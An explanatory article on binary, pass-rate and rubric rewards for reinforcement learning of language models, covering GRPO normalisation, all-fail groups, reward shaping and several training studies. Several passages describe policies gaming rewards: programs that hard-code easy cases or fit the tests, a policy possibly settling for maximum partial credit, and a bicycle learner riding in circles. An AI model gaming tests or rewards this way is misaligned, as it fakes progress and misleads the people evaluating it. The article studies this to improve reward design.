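# Rubric-Based Partial Credit and Binary Correctness Rewards in Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

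## What are binary, partial-credit and rubric rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response, a separate checking procedure scores it, and the training algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is called the reward. A binary reward is 1 for a fully correct response and 0 for anything else. Partial credit is a reward between 0 and 1 for a response that meets only some of its requirements, such as a program that passes seven of its ten tests. A rubric reward is based on checking the response against a written list of requirements, often weighted. The designer can combine the results of those checks into either a binary reward or partial credit.

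Researchers have moved beyond the plain binary reward for two reasons. First, on a hard programming problem, every program the model tries may fail at least one test, so all of them score 0 and the algorithm has no difference between them to learn from. Partial credit is meant to fix this. Second, no program can check the answers in much of medicine and most writing, a problem that rubrics try to solve.

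### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy samples several responses to each prompt, called rollouts, which form a rollout group. A verifier, which may be a program or another language model, checks each rollout to produce a reward. The algorithm then updates the policy's parameters, and the next step uses new rollouts from the updated policy.

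Much of the work on pass rates and rubrics makes that adjustment with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network alongside the policy to predict how much reward to expect, and that network is typically about as large as the policy itself. GRPO has no second network. It takes the average reward of the rollout group as the expectation. If *r*ᵢ is the reward of rollout *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, the advantage of that rollout is

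$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the policy answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. With a binary reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the text of the two correct rollouts more likely and the text of the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those advantages. If all eight rollouts score the same, every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Implementations usually add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero in this case. The full objective also limits the incentive to shift any token's probability too far in one update, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* sampled groups of 64 rollouts per question, and many later studies use 16.

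Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, call this the credit assignment problem, since the formula treats all positions in the response as equally responsible for the outcome. A sound paragraph in a failed response becomes less likely along with the error that caused the failure. Partial credit changes how the whole response scores relative to its group, but the resulting advantage still applies to good and bad passages alike.

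### Verifier, criteria and scale

Designing a reward of this kind involves three choices that people often conflate. The designer decides whether a program or a language model does the checking, whether there is one requirement or many, and whether the result is pass/fail or graded.

A program can check a response by running code against unit tests or comparing a final number with an answer key. Where that is impossible, a language model, called a judge, can read the response and return a verdict. The word "verifier" covers both programs and judges. Shen and colleagues describe rule-based programs as precise within their own domain but brittle outside it, and judges as flexible but prone to inconsistent results across prompts and models.

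A rubric can have one or more requirements, called criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that checking a response against an answer key is the same as using a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. Unit tests also fit this scheme if each test counts as a criterion that a program can check.

Binary and partial-credit rewards can be computed from the same checks. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the two usual rewards for code this way. Each problem comes with *K* unit tests, and the program gets a 1 or a 0 on each. The pass-rate reward is the fraction of the *K* tests that the program passes, while the binary reward is 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise.

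A rubric reward can be graded through the verdict on each criterion or through the aggregation, the rule that combines the verdicts into one reward. A verdict is usually met or not met, but it can also be a level on a scale. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for example, prompts its judge for an integer level on a single rubric item. The reward can be graded even when every verdict is yes/no, because the verdicts can be added up, and a designer can set a threshold that turns graded verdicts into a pass/fail reward.

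The combinations below all use the same GRPO update.

| Verifier | Criteria | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | One | Pass/fail | The final number matches the answer key |
| Program | Many | Pass/fail | The code passes all of its unit tests |
| Program | Many | Partial credit | The share of unit tests that the code passes |
| Judge | One overall impression | Graded | A rating from 1 to 10 |
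| Judge | Many | Partial credit | The weighted share of rubric criteria met |
| Judge | Many | Pass/fail | 1 only if the response meets every criterion |

A survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describes rubrics in training as "dense feedback signals", meaning that they give many distinct scores where a binary check gives two. This is true when the criteria are combined in a weighted sum, but an all-or-nothing rubric of twenty criteria can be as sparse as a suite of twenty unit tests that the code must pass in full. The survey also distinguishes three kinds of scoring by how finely they divide quality. Holistic scoring gives one overall judgment, analytic scoring grades each of several dimensions separately, and atomic scoring breaks quality down into yes/no propositions. Chen and colleagues regard holistic scoring as a precursor of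 rubrics because it has no explicit parts.

### One answer scored three ways

Rewards for the same response can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. The response tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby the same day, explains how to take a reliable temperature, and recommends no unsuitable medicine. It leaves out the warning signs that call for an ambulance. The rubric has four criteria, with the labels and weights that Gunjal and colleagues use.

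| Criterion | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby the same day | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Lists warning signs that call for an ambulance | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Explains how to take a reliable temperature | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

Under pass/fail scoring the reward is 0, because the response misses one criterion.

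The weighted sum adds the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total weight, so that prompts with long and short rubrics stay comparable. For criteria *c*ⱼ with verdicts of 0 or 1 and weights *w*ⱼ,

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j} = \frac{1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9}{2.9} \approx 0.76$$

Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively ("avoids ..."), which is why avoiding aspirin adds to the score here.

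For a single rating, the judge reads the prompt and the response, without the rubric, and returns a number from 1 to 10. If ratings are rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, a rating of 7 gives a reward of 0.67. This reward doesn't show which requirement the response missed, and another judge might well have returned a 5 or an 8. Gunjal and colleagues train with such ratings as a baseline and also test a hybrid in which the judge receives the rubric but still returns one overall rating.

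If the answer instead listed the warning signs but recommended aspirin, which doctors avoid giving to babies with a fever, the weighted sum would be 2.0 / 2.9, or 0.69. This dangerous answer would score only 0.07 below the one that was merely incomplete. Pass/fail scoring would give both answers 0. A designer may want either result, but which one they get depends on the weights and the aggregation, even if the judge is right on every criterion.

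### Preference models and step rewards

Two other kinds of reward also produce graded numbers, and neither is partial credit in the sense above.

A learned preference model is the usual source of reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the first generation of chat assistants. Human annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on many such comparisons. In the standard formulation, which Shen and colleagues set out, the probability that people prefer response *a* to response *b* is σ(*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)), where *R* is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only differences between scores matter in this formula. A score of 2.3 doesn't show how many requirements a response has met, because there are no stated requirements. Gunjal and colleagues object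 that such models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, and that they need large numbers of comparisons. A judge's 1–10 rating doesn't show the reasons behind it either, though it requires no preference data for the task.

Some rewards apply to individual reasoning steps instead of the whole response. *DeepSeekMath* tried both with GRPO. Under outcome supervision, a rollout receives one reward at its end, and all its tokens share the normalised value. Under process supervision, a second model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones, so tokens in the same response can have different advantages. Chen and colleagues explain that one motive for scoring steps is to catch a correct answer that rests on faulty reasoning. A pass rate or a weighted rubric score, by contrast, is a single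 number for the finished output, even when some of the rubric's criteria concern the reasoning.

### From unit tests to written criteria

The models used in work from before 2025 are obsolete, but several of the reward designs are still in use.

Reinforcement learning with these rewards was applied to code early because a computer can run it. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) traces the work from CompCoder (2022), which rewarded code for compiling, to *CodeRL* (2022), which rewarded code for passing unit tests. *CodeRL* gave +1.0 to a program that passed every test, −0.3 to one that failed any test, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1.0 for code that did not compile. This scale has four levels but gives no credit for passing most of the tests, since a program that fails one test in twenty gets the same −0.3 as a program that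 fails all twenty. *CodeRL* also subtracted the score of a baseline program, which the policy generated by always choosing the most probable next token. GRPO's group mean later served the same purpose. In 2025 DeepSeek's reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 combined GRPO with rewards that a program can verify, and according to Shen and colleagues this produced strong mathematical reasoning. The same year, several groups training models for code replaced the all-tests reward with the pass rate. Li and colleagues, who cite Xiaomi's MiMo models among the examples, observe that hardly anyone had compared the two rewards.

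Written criteria also have a separate origin in safety training. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, set out about ten principles in plain language. A language model compared pairs of responses using a principle, the developers trained a preference model on the results (mixed with human judgments of helpfulness), and that preference model supplied the reward. The principles therefore shaped the reward only indirectly, since no component of the system scored a response against them while the policy was learning.

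Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used rules directly in the reward instead of first distilling them into a preference model, which they argued can lose detail. They also argued that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model too much discretion, so they broke the desired behaviour into yes/no propositions, for instance that a refusal contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's morals. A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true of a response. During training, the method added a weighted sum of features built from these probabilities, with weights fitted to synthetic comparisons, to the score from an ordinary preference model. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, it scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a baseline with human feedback. This was effectively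 a rubric reward, although the rules depended on the type of response that the policy called for (a firm refusal, a gentle one or compliance) and not on the individual prompt.

Researchers began using rubrics for individual prompts in training in 2025. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark from that year, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Few training projects could obtain that much expert time. Gunjal and colleagues instead had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe the shift from constitutions to prompt-specific rubrics in Bayesian terms. A constitution is a prior over what counts as quality, fixed before the prompt is known, and a prompt-specific rubric is the result of conditioning that prior on the prompt.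 They concede that the analogy is loose for many systems. In the newest approach, which Chen and colleagues date from 2026, models generate and revise the criteria themselves during training.

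## What does partial credit change in the learning signal and in the goal?

Partial credit is meant to break ties between failed rollouts, but it can also change which answering strategy gets the highest reward. A policy may then score well while producing few fully correct responses. Both the tie-breaking and the change in strategy follow from the advantage formula and simple arithmetic.

### When every rollout fails

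Suppose that each rollout for a prompt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. A group of *N* rollouts then contains no success with probability

$$P(\text{all fail}) = (1-p)^N$$

Under a binary reward, a group in which every rollout fails adds nothing to the update. With 16 rollouts per group, this happens in 85% of groups when the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, and in 44% when it solves the problem 5% of the time. Larger groups make this less likely, but the compute needed for sampling grows in proportion to group size.

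| Success rate *p* | All fail, *N* = 8 | All fail, *N* = 16 | All fail, *N* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

At a 1% success rate, it takes about 230 rollouts per prompt to bring the all-fail share down to 10%.

A prompt that the policy has mastered gives no signal either, because a group of *N* successes, which occurs with probability *p*^*N*, also has identical rewards. For groups of eight, *DRIFT* (2026) puts the useful range at success rates between about 18% and 82%, where at least 80% of groups contain both a success and a failure. *I-SDPO* (2026) points out that only an all-fail group shows that the policy has not found a solution. Such a group leaves the policy stuck on a prompt where it still has a lot to learn, while an all-success group wastes computation.

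Real training sets mix easy and hard prompts, which makes all-fail groups more common than the average success rate suggests. If half the prompts have a success rate of 1% and half have 19%, the average is 10%, but 44% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no success. If every prompt had a success rate of 10%, only 19% of groups would contain none. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) measured the share of groups whose rollouts all succeeded or all failed during a training run. It matched the predicted share almost exactly (R² = 0.999), and it rose as training went on because the policy solved more and more prompts on every rollout.

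With a small model and a small group, most of the training signal can vanish. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained the one-billion-parameter model LLaMA-3.2-1B on 200 short Python exercises from MBPP, using four rollouts per problem and a binary reward. Over the course of training, 83% of the responses scored 0 and 74% of the groups had no advantage to learn from. The policy earned almost no reward for roughly the first 600 steps. If every problem had had the same 17% success rate throughout, a little under half of the groups would have had no advantage, so the successes must have clustered on certain problems or later in the run.

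Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured flat groups on a different task. Their policy, Qwen3-1.7B, rewrites a user's question as a search query, and a fixed search system then looks for passages that contain the answer. The binary reward is 1 if such a passage appears among the top results. Before training, they sampled a group of eight rewrites per question and applied several rewards to the same search results. The binary reward varied within only 6.5% of groups, compared with 17.5% for a coarse reward with several levels and 41.4% for a graded score based on how many answer passages the search found and how high they ranked.

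Bansal and colleagues report that all eight rewrites scored 0 in 18.34% of groups. If this figure and the share of flat groups describe the same groups, about three quarters of the flat groups were unanimous successes. Much of the signal the graded reward added therefore distinguished good results from slightly better ones. The graded reward also left more than half of the groups flat, although the paper's diagram of the method shows every prompt giving a usable gradient under that reward.

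*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and found that those with a higher share of problems with no correct rollout performed worse (r = −0.86). This correlation is weak evidence that these all-fail groups hold training back, since a weaker policy fails on more problems anyway.

Partial credit is one of several remedies for flat groups. Some methods skip prompts that are likely to produce them, or keep sampling until a group is mixed. This saves computation, but the policy still learns nothing from problems it never solves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such problems the "dead zone". On its hard set, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of problems within 16 attempts. The paper's method starts the policy partway through a reference solution, so that some rollouts reach the right answer and the reward can stay binary.

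Partial credit leaves the prompt and the rollouts unchanged but lets the reward rank failed attempts. If four programs pass 2, 5, 5 and 9 of their ten tests, a binary reward gives all of them 0. Using the pass rates as rewards gives advantages of about −1.31, −0.10, −0.10 and +1.51, so the update moves the policy towards the program that passed nine.

### Small differences at full strength

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes their scale. A group with one success and three equally scored failures therefore gets the same advantages as a group of four failures in which one scores slightly higher than the other three, which are tied.

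| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.5125 | 0.0217 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

Suppose the 0.05 difference is one test in twenty, which the fourth program passes only because it returns 0 by default and the expected output happens to be 0. The update reinforces that program as strongly as it would reinforce the only correct answer in a group.

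*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves the general result. Adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. The squared advantages also add up to the same total in every group that has any spread, however small. (This ignores the small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation.)

Dividing by the standard deviation does little harm with binary rewards, because a group with both correct and incorrect rollouts can't have a very small spread. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is smallest when one rollout differs from the other seven, and even then it is only about a third below its value for an even split. With partial credit, the spread has no such lower limit. Rewards in a group can differ by only 0.01, and the division scales them up to the same spread as in any other group.

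If small differences in reward are partly due to chance, the policy receives large updates in arbitrary directions. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* deals with recommender systems, whose rewards come from a limited sample of people's choices. When the rewards in a group differ by no more than the sampling error, the direction of each update depends on which people were sampled. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of the estimated update for a prompt. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples it, other things equal. The bound is zero if the reward has no noise, as with unit tests that always give the same result. A judge that gives different verdicts on the same response adds such noise.

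*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the example above, this would give the best rollout an advantage of 0.75 in the first group and 0.0375 in the second, a twentyfold difference that matches the difference in the rewards. The change improved performance where the rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference with binary rewards in mathematics. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* analyses a compromise that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that groups with little spread get little weight.

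Not dividing by the standard deviation gives rare correct rollouts on hard prompts a smaller advantage. When one rollout in 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9 with the division and 0.94 without it. It is a matter of judgment whether the larger value usefully emphasizes a rare success or causes instability, and *Max Out GRPO Signal* treats it as a source of instability.

Partial credit can also give a failed response a positive advantage, since the response only has to score above the group's mean. *CoRPO* (2025) argues that training should never reinforce a response known to be wrong. That rule would exclude the main use of partial credit, which is to reinforce the best of several failures in the hope that better failures lead to successes. Which side is right depends on whether a higher partial score means that the policy is closer to a correct answer. A program that hard-codes the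 easy cases may pass eight tests out of ten but have no way to pass the other two, while a program with the right algorithm and an off-by-one error may fail all ten, although changing a single character would fix it. Here the pass rate favors the program that is further from correct, and only experiments can show how common such cases are.

The same thing happens in groups that do contain a success. Suppose four programs have pass rates of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0. A binary reward gives the correct program an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. With the pass rate as the reward, the advantages are about +0.74, +0.49, +0.49 and −1.72. The correct program's advantage falls by more than half, and the update now reinforces the two programs that nearly work instead of discouraging them. Partial credit has weakened the preference for full correctness in a group where it was not needed to break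 a tie.

### A different best method

Weaker preferences of this kind can add up to a different goal. Imagine that a policy can approach a type of problem in two ways. The safe method always produces a response worth 0.8, which is never fully correct. The risky method is fully correct 60% of the time and otherwise produces a response worth 0.3. Its average under partial credit is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.72$$

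so the safe method earns more. Under a binary reward the safe method earns 0 and the risky one 0.6.

If five rollouts in a group of ten use the safe method, five use the risky one, and three of the risky attempts succeed, the group's mean reward with partial credit is 0.76. Each safe rollout is 0.04 above the mean, each risky success 0.24 above it and each risky failure 0.46 below it. These differences add up to +0.20 for the safe rollouts and −0.20 for the risky ones, so the policy moves towards the safe method, even though each risky success is reinforced most strongly. With a binary reward, the totals are −1.5 for the safe method and +1.5 for the risky one, so the policy moves towards the risky method. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales all ten differences equally and doesn't change the direction of either update.

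Which preference is better depends on how the response will be used. If a user can run the tests and try again, three independent attempts with the risky method produce at least one correct program 94% of the time, while the safe method never produces one. If the response is a summary that someone will read once and act on, a reliable 0.8 may be worth more than a chance at a full score. With these scores, the risky method has the higher average score once its success rate passes about 71%.

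The conflict disappears if the policy can learn a method that is always fully correct. Such a method has the highest possible average under either reward, as long as only a fully correct response earns 1. Partial credit changes the goal on prompts where full correctness is unattainable or unreliable, which are the prompts researchers introduce it for.

### Reward shaping and its limits

Reinforcement learning had a theory of reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for progress towards a goal, long before language models. A learner trained this way may collect the progress rewards and neglect the goal. Klassen (2016) retells a stock example in lecture slides on the theory's founding paper. A learner riding a simulated bicycle earned a reward for moving closer to its destination and received no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles.

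Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, for example a measure of how close the bicycle is to its destination. Moving from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number that determines how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. Training on language normally uses γ = 1. Moving closer earns something, and moving back costs the same amount, so a full circle earns nothing. The proof shows that adding *F* never changes which policies are optimal.

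For a language model, the starting state *s*₀ is the prompt, each new token leads to a new state, and the last state *s*_*T* is the finished response. When the extra rewards are summed over a response, all the potentials in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The guarantee requires the potential at the end to be the same for every finished response, usually zero. The shaping then adds the same total, −Φ(*s*₀), to every response to a prompt, so their order doesn't change.

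A partial-credit score at the end of a response breaks this condition. In the example of the two methods, partial credit adds 0.8 to a safe response, 0.3 to a risky failure and nothing to a full success. These additions depend on the finished response, so they can't cancel. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows the converse, that any extra reward outside this form (apart from rescaling the original reward) may make the learned policy suboptimal unless the designer knows more about the task. An end-of-response score therefore has no general guarantee of keeping the learned policy optimal, though it isn't always harmful.

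When GRPO uses one reward per response, potential-based shaping has no effect. It adds the same total to every rollout in a group, and subtracting the group's mean removes that total. A group of failed responses therefore still provides no learning signal. Only a score that differs between finished responses can separate them, and such a score falls outside the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Potential-based shaping can help only when the algorithm gives credit to separate steps within a response.

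A designer can limit the damage by keeping partial credit small. If the partial scores above shrink to a tenth of their size, the safe method earns 0.08 and the risky one 0.612, so the order matches the binary reward again. Under GRPO, shrinking the scores doesn't weaken the signal in an all-fail group, because dividing by the standard deviation restores it to full size, but the division also restores the noise. In groups that contain a success, the small scores hardly matter.

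### Training with sparse and dense rewards

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) compared sparse and dense rewards in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They used two simple tasks so that they could control the policy's chance of success before training.

In one task the model had to produce the "box of chocolates" line from the film *Forrest Gump*. The sparse reward was 1 for a response that contained the line, minus a penalty for extra text, and 0 otherwise. The dense reward was 1 for an exact match and fell towards 0 with increasing edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the line.

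The other task was a single problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The problem is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The sparse reward was 1 for the correct answer, 117. For the dense reward, a judge model with 32 billion parameters checked each response for five milestones, such as setting up a valid factorisation or noticing that one pair had been counted twice. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The answer 118, which results from missing the double count, earned 0.6. Responses lost 0.3 for repeating themselves without making progress and 0.5 for not giving the answer in the required format.

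The unequal weights reduce the reward for a safe method that completes only the early milestones. Clay and colleagues reason that if every milestone were worth 0.15, a policy could complete three, stop, and earn 0.45 without risking the harder steps. With the increasing weights, the first three milestones earn only 0.20.

The results for unmodified starting models show where the dense reward helped. The percentages are the share of responses that contained the line or gave the correct answer.

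| Task and model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film line, Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Film line, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Film line, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Film line, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

The sparse reward worked for Qwen2-7B after about 40 steps without progress, because the model already produced the line often enough. The smaller models rarely produced it, and the dense reward worked better for them. On the AIME problem, the policy became nearly always right with the dense reward but barely improved without it.

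Clay and colleagues also varied the models' starting point before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning some on the target and training others to avoid it. The models fine-tuned on the target did well with the sparse reward, and on the film line the dense reward gave them fewer exact matches. They think this is probably because the edit-distance reward is almost as high for a near copy as for the exact line. On the AIME problem, the models fine-tuned on the target did about equally well with either reward, reaching 85.9% with the sparse reward and 86.7% with the dense one.

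The models trained to avoid the target never recovered it under either reward. On the AIME problem, such a model's average dense reward rose to about 0.6 while its share of correct answers stayed at 0%. Clay and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model relearned the intermediate steps. But 0.6 is also the most a wrong answer can earn, and a response can get it by completing all five milestones or by answering 118. A policy that had converged on maximum partial credit would therefore produce the same curve.

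In Clay and colleagues' experiments, the dense reward worked where the starting model succeeded between about 0.3% and 4% of the time, and it failed in every case that started at 0%. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that an accurate dense reward can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the starting model, which they set against the view that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing abilities more reliable. The AIME result also comes from training and testing on one problem, with milestones written for that problem by people who knew the solution. It shows that good partial credit can make training succeed on a hard prompt where it would otherwise fail, but not that anyone can write such a reward for thousands of prompts at once.

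The search-query experiment by Bansal and colleagues used a less tailored reward on 79,000 training questions and had a more modest result. They measured how often an answer passage appeared in the top three search results. The rate was 71.91% with the original questions. It fell to 67.90% when a model was prompted to rewrite them without reinforcement learning, and training with the binary reward barely changed it, to 67.96%. Training with the graded retrieval score raised it to 71.94%, about the same as without rewriting. For the top ten results, the rate with this graded reward was 81.96%, lower than the 83.32% for the original questions.

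The rewriter beat the unaltered question only after Bansal and colleagues added a rubric to the reward. They had experts explain why some rewrites work better than others, then turned the explanations into four criteria, such as keeping the user's intent and naming the key entities, which a judge scored from 0 to 2. The top-three figure rose to between 73.62% and 74.00%, depending on the rubric's weight in the reward. Two other judges, which were not used in training or given the rubric, also rated the final answers slightly higher. The rubric raised the share of groups with any spread in reward only from 41.4% to about 44%, so the denser signal can hardly explain the improvement, and more of it probably came from what the criteria measured.

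## Does partial credit beat pass/fail when tests can check the answer?

For programming problems, rewarding the share of tests passed has not produced better models than the binary reward in direct comparisons. Partial credit did better in one study, which changed how much each test counts and kept a binary reward alongside it. Code suits this comparison because one run of the unit tests provides both rewards, so two training runs can differ only in the reward. Most of the evidence comes from open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters solving competition-style problems.

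### The same training with two rewards

Li and colleagues trained two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, and one non-reasoning model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They pooled Python problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, using 3,521 for training and 403 newer ones for testing. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, and so produced about 786,000 programs. They kept every setting except the reward the same.

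All three models were trained with GRPO. The DeepSeek model was also trained with RLOO ("reinforce leave-one-out"), an algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the mean reward of the other 15 and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that pass every test, and pass@16 is the share of problems where at least one of 16 attempts passes every test. All figures below are percentages on the test problems.

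| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO on the DeepSeek model, the pass-rate run led clearly early in training, but the binary run caught up. The early lead was much smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suspect the difference comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies small reward gaps between failed programs while full passes are still rare.

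Three of the four pass@1 comparisons differ by 0.3 points or less. With Qwen3-4B, the binary reward leads by 2.2 points, but Li and colleagues report only one result per setting, and chance alone can produce a gap of that size. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained the same model three times to write Lua, with a binary reward and identical settings, and it scored 19.87%, 21.58% and 23.00% on their benchmark.

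The pass@16 results are harder to attribute to chance, because the pass-rate run scores 1.7 to 2.3 points lower in all four pairs, although the pairs share test problems and so aren't independent. Equal pass@1 with lower pass@16 means the pass-rate policy's successes are concentrated on fewer problems. Someone who can sample several programs and test each one would therefore do slightly better with the model trained on the binary reward.

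Li and colleagues also compared which training problems the DeepSeek model could solve after each GRPO run, counting a problem as solved if any sampled program passed all its tests. Both runs solved 2,650 problems and both failed on 774. Of the remaining 97, one run solved 52 and the other solved 45. The main argument for partial credit is that it lets a policy learn from problems it never solves, so if it helped, the pass-rate run should have solved a sizeable group of problems that the binary run did not. On the test problems, the binary run solved 15 that the pass-rate run missed, and the reverse happened 8 times.

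### Where the extra signal went

The pass rate did supply more signal. Among the rollout groups whose rewards varied, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs in those groups scored strictly between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the direction of the updates.

They took an early checkpoint from the pass-rate run and collected problems on which none of the 16 rollouts passed every test. For each problem they had a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write a program that did pass, and they kept the 392 problems for which it succeeded. Call this reference program *y*\*. They then applied one small update of the kind GRPO would make,

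$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, η is a small step size, and *A*ᵢ is the advantage of rollout *y*ᵢ on problem *x*. The quantity of interest is how much more likely the updated policy is to write the reference program:

$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y^* \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

Across the 392 problems, Δ clustered tightly around zero. The pass-rate reward updated the policy where the binary reward would not have, but the update moved the policy hardly any closer to the reference program. When Li and colleagues added a reworded copy of the reference program, with a reward of 1, to each group, Δ became noticeably more positive under both rewards.

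That contrast shows that the probe can detect progress, but the result was almost guaranteed because the added program was a paraphrase of the one being measured. The probe also tracks only one correct program, written by a different model, so an update towards another correct program could leave Δ at zero or even lower it.

Li and colleagues picked 20 groups at random and applied the update for one rollout at a time. In many groups, some rollouts raised the reference program's probability and others lowered it, so their effects largely cancelled. This is a likely reason for the weak overall effect.

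DeepSeek-R1 then acted as a judge and compared each failed program with the reference. It separated near misses, which a small fix could repair, from programs that used a different core algorithm, were fitted to the tests, or ran too slowly. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 116 of those (36.5%), a program of the second kind had a higher pass rate than every near miss. In the other 63.5%, the best near miss had a pass rate at least as high as any program of the second kind. The pass rate is therefore an unreliable guide to how close a program is to correct, though better than none.

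In one group, for example, the programs had to compute, for each cell in a grid of integers, the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. One program multiplied the whole grid into a single enormous integer and divided it by each cell in turn. It passed 84% of the tests and then ran out of time. Another program contained a logical error, but Li and colleagues judged it a better starting point for a correct solution. Because it passed fewer tests, the update made the policy less likely to write programs like it and more likely to write programs like the brute-force one.

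Li and colleagues found conflicting advantages in 57.4% of the 392 groups. They counted a conflict whenever at least one program of the wrong kind had a positive advantage and at least one near miss had a negative one, which is an easy condition to meet with 16 programs in a group. The figure also depends heavily on the judge. It fell to between 21.5% and 26.6% when GPT-5.4 did the labelling, and it was 21.7% with DeepSeek-R1 under a stricter definition of the wrong kind. The share of groups in which the best program of the wrong kind outscored the best near miss varied less, from 28.8% to 37.4% across all the judges and prompts they tried. A program that uses a different algorithm from the reference could also still lead to a correct solution, because many problems have several good solutions.

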